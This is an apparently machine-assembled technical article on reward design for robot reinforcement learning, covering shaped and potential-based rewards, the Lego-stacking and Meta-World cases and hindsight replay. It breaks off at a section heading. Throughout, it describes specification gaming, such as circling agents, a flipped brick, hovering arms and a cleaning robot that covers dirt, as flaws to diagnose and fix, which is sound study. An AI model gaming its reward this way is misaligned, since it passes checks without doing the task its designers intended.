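# Reward design for robot reinforcement learning and what learned behaviour reveals about reward flaws

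## What a reward function is and why designers shape it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. In robotics, the program controls a machine, such as an arm with a gripper. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that gives the robot a number at each time step and is often only a few lines of code. Training adjusts the robot's behaviour to maximise the total of these numbers. In the basic method, this rule is the robot's only source of information about what the designer wants. The rule may reward something other than what the designer wants, a mismatch that researchers call reward misspecification. The robot then learns to do whatever the rule rewards.

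A good reward function is hard to write. A reward that matches the task exactly usually gives the robot too little to learn from, so designers add extra rewards as hints, but the robot can then earn more from a hint than from completing the task.

### The learning loop

A robot arm might have to move a cube to a mark painted on a table. Many times a second, the control program reads the joint angles and the positions of the gripper and cube, then computes an action, such as a velocity for each joint and a command to open or close the fingers. The arm moves, the reward function produces a number, and the loop repeats. An episode ends when the cube is on the mark or time runs out, and everything then returns to a starting position.

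The policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does; today it is usually a neural network. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in that episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return, so a policy that finishes sooner earns more. With γ = 1, there is no discounting. An optimal policy has the highest possible average return. The learning algorithm searches for one by trying variations on the current behaviour and shifting the policy towards those that earned more.

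Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that an action in one state leads to another state, a reward function R and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

The most direct reward for the arm is 1 when the cube is on the mark and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning that the robot receives it only when it completes the task or reaches a specified event within it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that rewards exactly matching the true measure of a task are often sparse.

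An untrained policy, however, moves the arm more or less at random. Suppose the gripper drifts to the cube in one episode in 50, the fingers close on it properly in one in 50 of those episodes, and the arm then carries it to the mark one time in 100. About one episode in 250,000 earns any reward. In all the others the return is 0, so the algorithm has no basis for ranking one motion above another. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives long manipulation tasks as a standard case of this problem, because success registers only after a full sequence of reaching, grasping and placing. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells, and judged that even there random exploration would give a standard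 learning algorithm too little to learn from.

A shaped reward adds terms that reward progress or style on the way to the goal. robosuite, a library of simulated manipulation tasks, offers both sparse and shaped rewards for a task in which an arm opens a door. The sparse reward gives 1.0 for an open door. The shaped one gives up to 0.25 for bringing the arm close to the handle and has a separate component for rotation. Bahrpeyma traces the idea of shaping back to B. F. Skinner's work on conditioning in the 1930s, by way of early behaviour training for physical robots. In the usual notation, the designer trains the robot on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the shaping, then judges it on R alone. It is also good practice to test whether the robot did the task using a success measure computed separately from the training reward.

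### The usual reward terms

A shaped reward is typically a weighted sum, and the same terms recur from one project to the next.

| Task | Reward term | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Reach | A short distance between gripper and object |
| | Grasp | Fingers closed on the object |
| | Lift | Height of the object above the table |
| | Place | A short distance between object and target |
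| | Success bonus | Completion of the task, often as one large sum |
| | Action penalty | Negative: large or abrupt commands, fast joints |
| Striking | Approach | A short distance between tool and ball or puck |
| | Alignment | A tool position behind the object, on the line to the target |
| | Contact | A hit |
| | Speed after contact | Speed of the object, often only its component towards the target |
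| | Landing point | A short distance between where the object ends up and the target |

Striking has its own list of reward terms because the robot cannot influence the ball after hitting it. The outcome is known only many steps after the motion that decided it, so the terms for alignment and for speed after contact provide earlier feedback.

The formula for each reward term matters as much as the choice of terms. The tutorial code in SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation* has a reach term of 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance from gripper to cube in metres. This gives a reward of 0.90 per step at 1 cm, 0.24 at 10 cm and only 0.005 at 30 cm, so an arm that starts far away gets almost no guidance. The code's lift term is the height gained divided by 2 cm, with no upper limit. Holding the cube 10 cm up therefore gives 5 per step, five times the maximum reach reward.

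Designers also attach conditions to terms. In MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* task, the terms for carrying the cube to its target apply only while the cube is more than 4 cm up and in the gripper's grasp, so an arm that bats the cube towards the target gets no reward from these terms. The penalties on jerky commands and fast joints start with a weight of 0.0001, which rises to 0.1 after 10,000 steps. If the penalties were heavy from the start, standing still could be the best choice for an arm that has not yet found the cube. The code for BEHAVIOR's *grasp reward* compares whether the robot held the object a moment ago with whether it holds it now, and subtracts a penalty for large actions.

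The designer sets each weight in such a sum by judging how much its term matters. Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that naively written terms can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants and lead to erratic performance.

### Paying for progress can pay for circling

Suppose the designer rewards the arm for getting closer to the cube, giving 0.5 for moving from 1.0 m to 0.5 m away, another 0.5 for covering the rest, and a success bonus of 1. Completing the task once gives a total reward of 2.0. If moving away carries no penalty, the arm can go from 1.0 m to 0.5 m, back away, and collect the 0.5 again. Five repetitions give 2.5, more than completing the task, and an episode long enough for fifty gives 25. An optimal policy under this reward would not pick up the cube early in the episode.

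A penalty for every step does not necessarily close the loophole. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small undiscounted example in which each step has a penalty of 1 and each step in the right direction adds a reward of 3. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, for a net reward of 1. An agent (a learner that acts) can repeat the pair indefinitely and exceed any total, including the reward of 100 for reaching the goal.

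Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant target. In their first attempts, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the target and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function," they wrote. The agent earned reward on the half of each circle that approached the target, and the other half brought no penalty.

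The general name for this is reward hacking, which means earning high reward while failing the intended task because the reward rule doesn't match the designers' intention. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for the same behaviour and describes around 60 collected examples, including an arm that flipped a brick over instead of stacking it. Another example, from the game Coast Runners, closely resembles the bicycle. The designers rewarded a boat for hitting green blocks along a race course, and it circled, hitting the same blocks without finishing the race. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) add a robot footballer that earns a bonus for getting the ball, where bonuses for touching it can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

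A surprising solution is not always a hack. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped brick with the Go program AlphaGo's move 37, which astonished human experts and was pivotal in the game. They argue that the two lie on one spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. In practice, the designer has to look at the behaviour, or at a success measure, and decide whether the solution does what the task was meant to achieve.

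### Potential-based shaping

The obvious repair for the circling arm is to charge for moving away exactly what the reward pays for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule and traced several well-known shaping failures to breaches of it. The designer chooses a potential Φ (phi), a function that assigns a number to every state according to how promising it looks; minus the distance to the cube would do. The shaping term for a step from state s to state s′ is then

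F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

that is, gamma times the next state's potential minus the current state's potential. To see what this does to the return, add up the discounted shaping terms of an episode with N steps:

- step 0 contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 1 contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 2 contributes γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)
- and so on, up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)

The γΦ(s₁) in step 0 cancels against the same quantity in step 1, the γ²Φ(s₂) in step 1 cancels against step 2, and the whole sum folds up like a telescope. Only the two ends remain:

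shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The policy cannot affect Φ(s₀), because the starting state is set before the first action. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as N grows. Shaping then adds the same constant to the return of every policy that starts from that state, so the ranking of the policies does not change and the best ones remain the best.

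For the arm, with Φ equal to minus the distance and no discounting, moving from 1.0 m to 0.5 m earns +0.5 and moving back earns −0.5, for a total of zero. With γ = 0.99, the move in earns 0.505 and the move back earns −0.49, for a discounted total of 0.0199. An arm that stays at 1.0 m for two steps earns 0.01 per step, which also gives a discounted total of 0.0199, so circling gains nothing over staying still. Bahrpeyma makes this point against the common statement that loops yield no shaping reward under the rule. Loops may yield some, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

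Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, only a shaping term with the potential form is certain to leave the optimal policies unchanged. Other shaping terms may be harmless in a particular task, but they are not guaranteed to be harmless in every environment.

Although the shaping term changes no ranking, it helps by delivering information earlier. The robot gets feedback on its first move towards the cube, whereas the sparse reward would give it none until the end. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora for simple algorithms that keep a table of estimated returns. Under common ways of choosing actions, potential-based shaping has the same effect on them as starting the table at Φ instead of at zero. The potential is therefore a first guess at the return from each state, and the better the guess, the less there is to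 learn. Klassen gives an example for a grid in which 80 per cent of attempted moves succeed and each step has a reward of −1. The guess for each cell is minus the number of cells to the goal, divided by 0.8.

The theorem covers which policies are best, but not whether an algorithm finds them or how quickly. Shaping that preserves the best policies also preserves any faults in the original reward. In Osei's grid, a cleaning robot's reward came from a cheap sensor that counted the cells not reading as dirty, so throwing a rug over dirt earned as much reward as removing it. Osei used potential-based shaping to guide the robot towards the dirt, but after 500 episodes the final policy covered dirt twice and delivered none to the bin.

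### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Robot training nearly always runs in episodes, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. It depends on where the episode stops, which depends on what the robot did, so it can change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample with two final states. Entering the first earns a reward of 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the robot should choose the second. If the designer gives the first state a potential of 1000 and the second a potential of 10, the shaped rewards for entering them from a starting state with potential 0 are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the robot earns more shaped reward by choosing the first state.

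The remedy is to set Φ(s_N) = 0 for whatever state the episode ends in. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping subtracts on each transition the potential it added on the previous one, and no transition follows the last state to subtract its potential. Grześ points out that a time limit also creates final states, since it can stop the arm anywhere. A state that comes last in one episode may keep its ordinary potential in another that continues past it. Setting only the last shaping reward to zero, as Grześ earlier suggested, does not work because the imbalance can reappear one step before the end.

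With γ = 1, an arm that starts 1.0 m from the cube and moves to 0.2 m away earns 0.8 on the way. It earns another 0.2 when time runs out, because the potential jumps from −0.2 to 0. An arm that never moves earns the same total of 1.0, all of it when time runs out.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback of that equality. When the only task reward is at the goal, all trajectories that miss the goal have the same return, even near misses. The paper suggests that a designer may sometimes want to give up the guarantee for faster learning. Designers of many working rewards do this without saying so. For instance, the SAPIEN reach term rewards the robot for being near the cube at every step, and nothing later subtracts that reward.

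### Three causes of unwanted behaviour

A flawed reward is one possible reason a robot behaves badly after training. The learning algorithm may also be stuck short of the optimum, as when an arm has learned to hover over the cube and never tries closing its fingers. Or the simulator, where most of this training takes place, may be inaccurate, for example with so much friction that a simulated cube sticks to a single finger.

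Andrew Ng, co-author of the shaping theorem, showed how to separate these causes in his Stanford University lectures, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*. His example is an autonomous helicopter whose controller learns in simulation to minimise a cost, the squared distance between the helicopter's position and the desired one. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) If the simulator is accurate, the algorithm minimises the cost, and minimising the cost amounts to flying correctly, then the real helicopter will fly well. When it flies badly, at least one of these three assumptions is false. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in the air, the simulator is probably at fault. If it flies badly in both, the fault lies with the algorithm or the cost.

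Engineers fix a wrong reward by changing its terms or weights, a stuck algorithm by adding exploration or demonstrations, and a faulty simulator by improving its physics. If they guess at the cause of a failure, they may spend weeks on the wrong fix.

### The scripted comparison

To tell whether the reward or the algorithm caused a flawed behaviour, the designer needs a second trajectory that shows the intended behaviour. For a robot arm, an engineer can usually script this as a series of gripper positions. The designer runs the script and the learned policy from the same starting position, scores both with the training reward, and compares the returns. If the learned trajectory scores higher although it does the job worse, the reward is at fault. If it scores lower, the algorithm is at fault, because it failed to find a behaviour with a higher return.

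Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test and applies it to a helicopter landing with its engine off, using a human pilot's landing as the reference. The reference only has to be better than the algorithm's landing, not optimal. A tie counts against the reward, since a sound reward would score the better landing higher. Ng recommends repeating the test over many failures and counting the results, so that effort goes toward fixing the source of most failures.

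Suppose the arm's reward is the SAPIEN reach term plus a bonus of 10 for a cube on the mark, which ends the episode. The time limit is 100 steps, and there is no discounting. The script places the cube in 40 steps, earning an average of 0.6 per step for reaching, and finishes with 24 + 10 = 34. The learned policy brings the gripper to within 1 cm of the cube in ten steps, earning 3 on the way, then hovers there for the other 90 steps at 0.9 each, for a total of 84. The reward is at fault. A breakdown by term shows that finishing the task forfeits the reach reward for all the remaining steps, and the bonus is too small to make up for it. Training software often prints such a breakdown anyway. The log in Isaac Sim's *Environment Setup and Validation* lists reaching, lifting, goal tracking, action rate and joint velocity on separate lines.

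Now suppose that training had gone less well and the arm had stayed 10 cm short of the cube for the whole episode. It would earn 0.24 a step, or 24 in all, against the script's 34. The comparison would correctly point to a fault in the algorithm. But the reward would still be flawed, and a better algorithm would take the arm straight to the hovering that earns 84. A higher score for the script shows only that the reward ranks those two trajectories correctly, not that it would correctly rank trajectories that training has yet to produce. Krakovna and colleagues likewise observe that correct rewards matter more as algorithms improve, because a weak algorithm may land near the intended behaviour where a strong one exploits the loophole.

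The scoring must use the discount factor from training, because a different one can change which policy scores higher. Without discounting, a script that receives a reward of 10 at step 60 outscores a learned policy that receives 2 at step 5. With γ = 0.95, the script's return is only 0.46, while the learned policy's is 1.55.

Designers can also make this kind of comparison before any training by scripting two policies. Osei wrote one that covered dirt and one that carried it to the bin, and ran both on 20 random layouts. The covering policy earned an average sensor reward of 24.0 and put no loads in the bin, while the delivery policy earned 23.9 and delivered an average of 3.6 loads. When the rewards are this close, the robot learns whichever behaviour is easier to find through exploration, and covering takes one action while delivery takes a sequence of them. To address both the reward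 and the exploration, Osei added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with a load undelivered, and mixed recorded examples of proper cleaning into the training data. In an earlier version, newer data had overwritten those examples, and performance fell back towards its level before the fixes despite the penalty. The final policy covered no dirt and delivered two out of four loads.

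The comparison is least reliable when the simulator is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count this as specification gaming because the designer had wrongly assumed that the physics would rule it out. A scripted walk could well score lower than the slide in the same simulator, and the reward would then be blamed even if rewarding forward movement was reasonable. To tell whether the simulator is at fault, someone has to check the contact forces or try the motion on a physical robot.

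## Stacking Lego bricks with a staged reward

For a long manipulation task, designers often split the work into stages and make each stage worth more per step than the one before. A robot stacking bricks would earn a little for reaching the first brick, more for lifting it, more again for carrying it to the second, and most for a finished stack. Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm with a reward of this kind in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017). The experiment is dated now that a simulated arm can learn to pick up a cube and hold it at a target in about a minute, as in *ManiSkill3* (Tao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024). But the 2017 paper reports unusually openly how its reward went wrong, and benchmarks still use rewards built in the same way.

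### The task and its stages

The robot was a simulated Jaco arm with six arm joints and three finger joints, and each action set the velocities of all nine. Two Lego Duplo bricks lay on a table. The policy observed the joint angles and velocities, the position and orientation of both bricks, and their distances from the pinch point, which is roughly where the fingertips would meet. An episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, so the arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one brick and stack it on the other.

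| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Pinch point close to the first brick | Up to 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Approach | Arm holding the brick, brick nearing the stacking site | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stacked | First brick stacked on the second | 1.0 |

The arm earns the value of its current stage at every step. Finishing a stack at step 50 therefore adds 100 to the return by the end of the 150-step episode, while holding the brick at the stacking site for the whole episode would add only 75. Popov and colleagues took a mean return above 100 as the sign of a policy that stacks reliably, and a policy that only holds the brick cannot reach that return.

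### What four versions of the reward taught

Popov and colleagues compared four versions, training ten agents on each from different random initial networks.

The agents made no progress on the full task with the sparse reward alone, because random exploration almost never led them to lift a brick and then stack it. A sparse reward had been enough for agents to learn each half separately, lifting a brick from the table and stacking a brick that started the episode in the gripper.

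Adding a reward of 0.25 for grasping the brick taught the agents to lift it, but very slowly. With another 0.125 for reaching the brick, they learned to grasp much sooner but got no further. Under this third version, a brick in the gripper earns 0.25 wherever the arm carries it, so the agent gets no feedback on whether it is moving the brick towards the stacking site. Only agents trained with the fourth version, which added smooth rewards for closeness to the first brick and then to the stacking site, could do the whole task.

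The policy trained on the full task succeeded in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starts. Separate policies for each half of the task succeeded in 99.2 per cent of trials for grasping and 98.2 per cent for stacking a brick already in the hand. Learning the full task took fewer than 10 million transitions (a transition is one step and its outcome), equivalent to less than ten hours on 16 robots. The simulator gave the policy exact brick positions, which a physical arm would need extra equipment to measure.

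### Three failures on the way

Popov and colleagues tried several rewards before settling on the one they published. They describe three failures in one sentence and a video, but do not say how often each occurred.

In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping produced a grasp unsuitable for stacking. The grasp reward depends on the brick's height, not on how the fingers hold it. A grip that tilts the brick or covers its underside earns the same 0.25 as a good one, but the brick will not fit onto the studs below. Tao and colleagues later faced the same problem and needed some reward engineering to get safer and more robust grasps from a policy that they trained in simulation and ran on a real arm. That policy succeeded in 22 of 24 trials.

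In another failure, the arm picked up the brick and never stacked it, because the grasp reward stopped before the stacking reward began. In the third, the arm flipped the brick over, because the code measured the grasp reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

### Why holding the brick can pay better than stacking it

The illustration below uses the published reward values to work through the arithmetic for the arm that never stacks. It ignores discounting and leaves out the first 30 steps because they are the same in every case.

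Suppose the arm has the brick at the stacking site from step 30.

- If it holds the brick there until step 150, it earns 120 × 0.5 = 60.
- If it tries to stack at step 50 and succeeds, it earns 20 × 0.5 for the wait and 100 × 1.0 for the stack, or 110.
- If it tries at step 50 and drops the brick, and the gripper then stays beside the fallen brick, it earns 10 + 100 × 0.125 = 22.5.

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its average reward is 110p + 22.5(1 − p). This exceeds the reward of 60 for holding on only when p is above 37.5/87.5, or about 43 per cent. An arm that is just beginning to learn and succeeds once in ten attempts would average about 31 by trying, about half of what it gets by holding on. Training therefore shifts the policy away from the attempts it needs for practice.

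The time of the attempt makes no difference to the threshold, which depends only on three rewards per step: h for holding, f after a failure and s after a success. Trying pays when

p > (h − f) / (s − f)

If holding the brick earned only the flat grasp reward of 0.25, the threshold would be 0.125/0.875, or about 14 per cent. The smooth approach reward got the agents past grasping, but it also tripled the success rate needed for trying to stack to earn more than holding. It probably made up for this by leading the agents to bring the brick to the right place, where an attempt is more likely to work.

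The threshold rises to about 48 per cent if letting go and settling the brick takes ten steps at 0.125, the kind of gap Popov and colleagues describe. It falls to about 13 per cent if the arm can recover a dropped brick and bring it back within 20 steps, because a failed attempt then still earns 52.5. Teaching the arm to recover from a drop can therefore help as much as changing the weights.

A designer can also raise the reward for a stack from 1.0 to 2.0 per step, which makes the threshold 20 per cent. Potential-based shaping would reward the approach once instead of at every step, so the robot would no longer collect reward by holding still. The scripted comparison would not catch this problem, because a scripted stack outscores holding by 110 to 60.

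### Two accounts of the flipped brick

The flipped brick became a standard example of specification gaming through the 2020 DeepMind article. That article cites the 2017 paper as its source but shares no authors with it, and the two describe the reward differently.

In the paper, the fault was in the grasp reward, an intermediate hint. Popov and colleagues do not identify the wrong reference point. They note in a published table that a brick can be 3 cm above the tabletop only if the arm is holding it. This assumption is reasonable if the code measures height at a suitable point, but a point on the underside of the brick rises when the brick rolls over, even without a grasp.

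Krakovna and colleagues instead describe a reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm is not touching the brick. This could not have been a grasp reward, because grasping requires touching the brick. It seems to test the finished result, with the brick high up and released, and they use it to show how hard it is to specify an outcome. They discuss badly designed shaping separately.

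The paper is better evidence of what happened than the 2020 article, because the people who ran the experiment wrote it. On their account, the flipped brick is a shaping error that can be fixed by measuring the height at a better point. The brick's centre, for instance, stays at the same height when the brick is turned upside down, although standing a long brick on end would still raise it. The repair in the 2020 article is a longer definition of a stack, in which the top face of the red brick must also be above its bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. A designer would want those conditions in the success measure, but they would not correct a faulty grasp reward, because the arm collects that reward before any stack exists.

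### What a recording of the stages would show

The return alone would not distinguish these failures, since a policy that holds the brick and one with a bad grip can both score about 60 in an episode. The time spent in each stage is more informative.

The arm that never stacks would spend nearly every step after the pickup in the approach stage and none in the stacked stage, with a steady reward close to 0.5 and no drops. A bad grip would also produce a long approach stage, but the reward would level off below 0.5 if the arm could not get the brick into position, or fall back to the reach level after each failed attempt. The flip is the hardest to spot because the record would jump from reach to grasp and stay there, just as it would after a clean lift. Detecting it requires a measurement from outside the reward, such as whether the fingers are in contact with both sides of the brick.

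Shukla, Tao and Su (2024), in *ManiSkill-HAB*, automated this kind of reading for a simulated mobile robot that tidies an apartment. Their program turns each trajectory into an ordered list of events: contact with the object, grasped, dropped, success, and excessive collisions (a cumulative force above 5,000 newtons). It then sorts the lists into types of success and failure. The arm that never stacks would produce only "contact, grasped". A bad grip would often add "dropped", and flipping the brick would produce "contact" without "grasped".

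The lists helped explain a weak result with a cracker box, which the robot's gripper can hold only across its shortest side. In one set of training scenes, a policy trained to pick up many objects succeeded with the box in 29 per cent of trials and never grasped it in 28 per cent. A policy trained on the box alone succeeded in 72 per cent and never grasped it in 2 per cent.

The same records also showed differences among successes. In a task of putting groceries away, Shukla and colleagues found that the robot released the object within 15 cm of its goal about as often as it dropped it from farther away. Both counted as success, and the simulator does not model breakage, so a designer could not have learned from the score that about half the successes were drops.

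### Starting episodes closer to the goal

Popov and colleagues also tried to make the task learnable without shaped rewards by changing where episodes begin. In the simpler version, some episodes started with both bricks on the table and others with the first brick already in the gripper. This improved the results for all three shaped rewards. Some agents rewarded only for grasping and stacking now learned the full task, but agents trained with the sparse reward still learned nothing.

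The finer version used a controller that could already stack. At the start of each episode, the controller ran for a random number of steps, between one and the number it usually needed to finish, and then the learning agent took over. Some episodes therefore began with the brick just above the stacking site, where random motion has a fair chance of completing the stack. Once the agent could succeed from there, it could learn from slightly earlier states, and so on back to the beginning of the task. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, while tests still used the full 150.

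With these starting states, the sparse reward was enough. All the agents learned a robust policy within 1 million transitions, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. None of the three failures could earn any reward, because there were no terms for reaching, grasping or holding. However, the million transitions do not include training the first controller, and training on a physical robot would require either such a controller or a human demonstrator.

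Current projects use the same idea. When a reward is hard to write, Tao and colleagues collect about ten demonstrations by remote control and train on them. One of the training methods resets the simulator to chosen states. Shukla and colleagues had trouble teaching their robot to open a kitchen drawer with a small handle, so they began 10 per cent of training episodes with the drawer already 20 per cent open. They did not change the starting states in the tests.

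### How current benchmarks write the stages

ManiSkill, a library of simulated robot tasks, includes a task much like the Lego one. An arm must put a red cube on a green one and let go. The reward in *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* is up to 2 per step for reaching the red cube, 4 to 5 for holding it (more as it nears the goal), 6 to 7 once it is on the green cube, and 8 for success. Episodes last 50 steps.

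Two features of the code address the failures of 2017. It measures positions at the centre of each cube, so flipping one earns nothing. It also rewards the release between grasping and stacking. The arm enters the stage worth 6 to 7 while its fingers are still around the cube, and part of the reward in that stage is for opening them. The reward in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* adds 1 for a grasp to the rewards for reaching and placing. That is safe there because the task does not require the arm to let go, but in a stacking task the arm would lose the added 1 when it released the cube.

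The stacking code counts the red cube as on the green one if their centres are up to about 3.3 cm apart horizontally, yet the cubes are only 4 cm wide. An arm can therefore earn more than 6 per step for holding the cube where it would fall if released. The success measure excludes such cases because it also requires the cube to be still and out of the gripper.

Whether an episode ends at success, which is set outside the reward function, matters even more. If the arm has the cube just above the goal at step 30, hovering there for the remaining 20 steps earns almost 100. Stacking at once earns about 160 if the episode continues, but only 8 if success ends it, as it normally does according to ManiSkill's *Introduction to Task Building*. In that case hovering earns more, unless the training program adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed the last state. ManiSkill's *Setup* page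 describes an option to keep episodes running after success and recommends it for fair evaluation. The evaluation code records the return separately from success at any point and success at the last step, so a policy that only hovers would show a high return and no successes.

*FlowDPG* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward for completed stages on physical robots. Two arms had to open an AirPods case, insert both earphones, close the case and put it down, in eight stages. The reward combined the change in estimated progress, a bonus for each new stage and a reward for finishing the task. The robots completed 92 per cent of episodes with all three terms and 76 per cent without the stage bonus. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker incentive to finish a stage instead of hovering near its end. The reported percentages are all multiples of four, which is consistent with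 25 episodes per condition, so the difference may be only four episodes.

With the final reward alone, completion fell to 60 per cent, below the 64 per cent of the robots' starting policy, which only imitated demonstrations. The robots often skipped the earphones and put the closed case straight down. A closed case in the gripper looks much the same with or without the earphones inside, and the reward no longer distinguished the two.

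Designers also have to decide how the program determines which stage the robot is in. ManiSkill's stacking code recalculates the stage at every step, so an arm that drops the cube returns to the reach stage. In *InterEvolve* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, each stage has its own reward code and completion condition, and the program moves down the list as the conditions are met. If a list only runs forwards, a robot that drops its object can remain in the carrying stage with empty hands. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) uses seven stages that mostly run forwards, but allows steps back during pickup and release so that the robots learn to recover. Without the stages, the robots tended to kick the object to its destination.

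### When a benchmark's rewards changed

Meta-World, a widely used set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, shows how much the choice of staged reward can affect published research. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that Meta-World's maintainers had replaced the original rewards (V1) with a new set (V2), and that later papers had compared scores obtained with one set to scores obtained with the other.

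The V1 rewards came from a single recipe for picking up an object and placing it beyond a wall: move above the object, descend, close the gripper, rise, move above the goal, descend. The designers adapted it to other tasks by deleting steps. For some tasks, no amount of optimising the reward would produce a policy with a high success rate. The scale of the rewards was also a problem, since the pick-and-place reward rose from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step.

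For V2, the designers wrote mostly separate rewards for the 50 tasks, on a common scale that reaches 10 when the robot solves the task. Each condition, such as "the gripper is at the object", gets a value between 0 and 1 according to how nearly the robot meets it. To require two conditions with values a and b at once, the code combines them with the Hamacher product:

ab / (a + b − ab)

If both values are 1, the result is 1. If one is 1 and the other is 0.2, the result is 0.2, so a robot cannot make up for a missed condition by doing better on one it already meets. The V2 rewards depend only on the current state, whereas V1 required a stored record that the gripper had closed.

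McLean and colleagues reran three methods for training one policy on many tasks, using both sets of rewards. The table gives success rates in per cent on ten tasks. The published scores all come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

| Method | Published | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

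MOORE's published score is 17 points higher than Soft Modularization's, but it was measured with the V2 rewards and Soft Modularization's with V1. When both use the same rewards, Soft Modularization leads by 10 points under V1 and by 1.7 under V2, though the V2 margin is too small to mean much. On all 50 tasks, MOORE's published lead of 12 points shrinks to a near tie under V2, at 65.3 against 65.8. This result is less certain because an appendix to the same paper lists MOORE's score as 72.0.

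McLean and colleagues think the difference in scale explains much of the effect. These methods train a network to predict future returns, and its errors were far larger with the V1 rewards, where returns varied widely between tasks. Scale also mattered for RL², which, like MAML, learns to adapt to new tasks. RL² takes past rewards as an input to its policy, and it did much worse with the V1 rewards, while MAML performed about the same with both versions.

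*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* had already noted the change in 2021, explaining that its baseline scores differed from those in the original Meta-World paper because the developers had rewritten many rewards after users reported problems. The new release of Meta-World offers V1 and V2 as separate options, and McLean and colleagues advise researchers to rerun older methods instead of copying their scores.

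## Pushing and striking an object towards a goal

In a 2017 experiment, simulated arms failed to learn to push a box across a table from a reward for reducing the box's distance to its goal. The task looks simpler than stacking, which has many steps and so needs a reward with many conditions. The distance reward also has the right optimum, since an arm does best by putting the box on the goal quickly and leaving it there.

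### Learning from missed goals

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated Fetch arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper on three tasks. In pushing, the arm had to move a box to a target on the table with its fingers locked. In sliding, it had to hit a puck so that it came to rest at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, the target was in the air. The standard reward was sparse. Each step earned 0 if it left the object within a set tolerance of the goal and −1 otherwise. Separately from its reward, an episode counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the goal, or 20 cm for sliding.

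The learning algorithm, DDPG, trains two neural networks. The critic predicts the return from an action, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to choose actions with higher predicted returns. With the sparse reward alone, DDPG solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for reaching rarely visited states led to some progress on the sliding task but none on the others. OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* describes months of failed attempts to train conventional algorithms on pick-and-place.

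Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) lets a policy learn from failed episodes. Suppose the arm pushes the box and it stops 12 cm to the right of the goal. Every step received a reward of −1, so the rewards don't show which actions were better. The same motion would have succeeded with the goal 12 cm further right. HER therefore stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once with the box's final position as the goal, and recalculates the rewards for the second copy. The policy takes the goal as an input, so it can learn from the second copy how to reach that position, and over many episodes it learns to reach others. HER can change the goal afterwards because the goal affects what the arm does but not how the box responds.

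With HER and the same sparse reward, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly. For sliding, this required relabelling each step with several positions that the puck reached later in the same episode. On a physical arm, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm in the observations, it succeeded in all five.

### The distance rewards that failed

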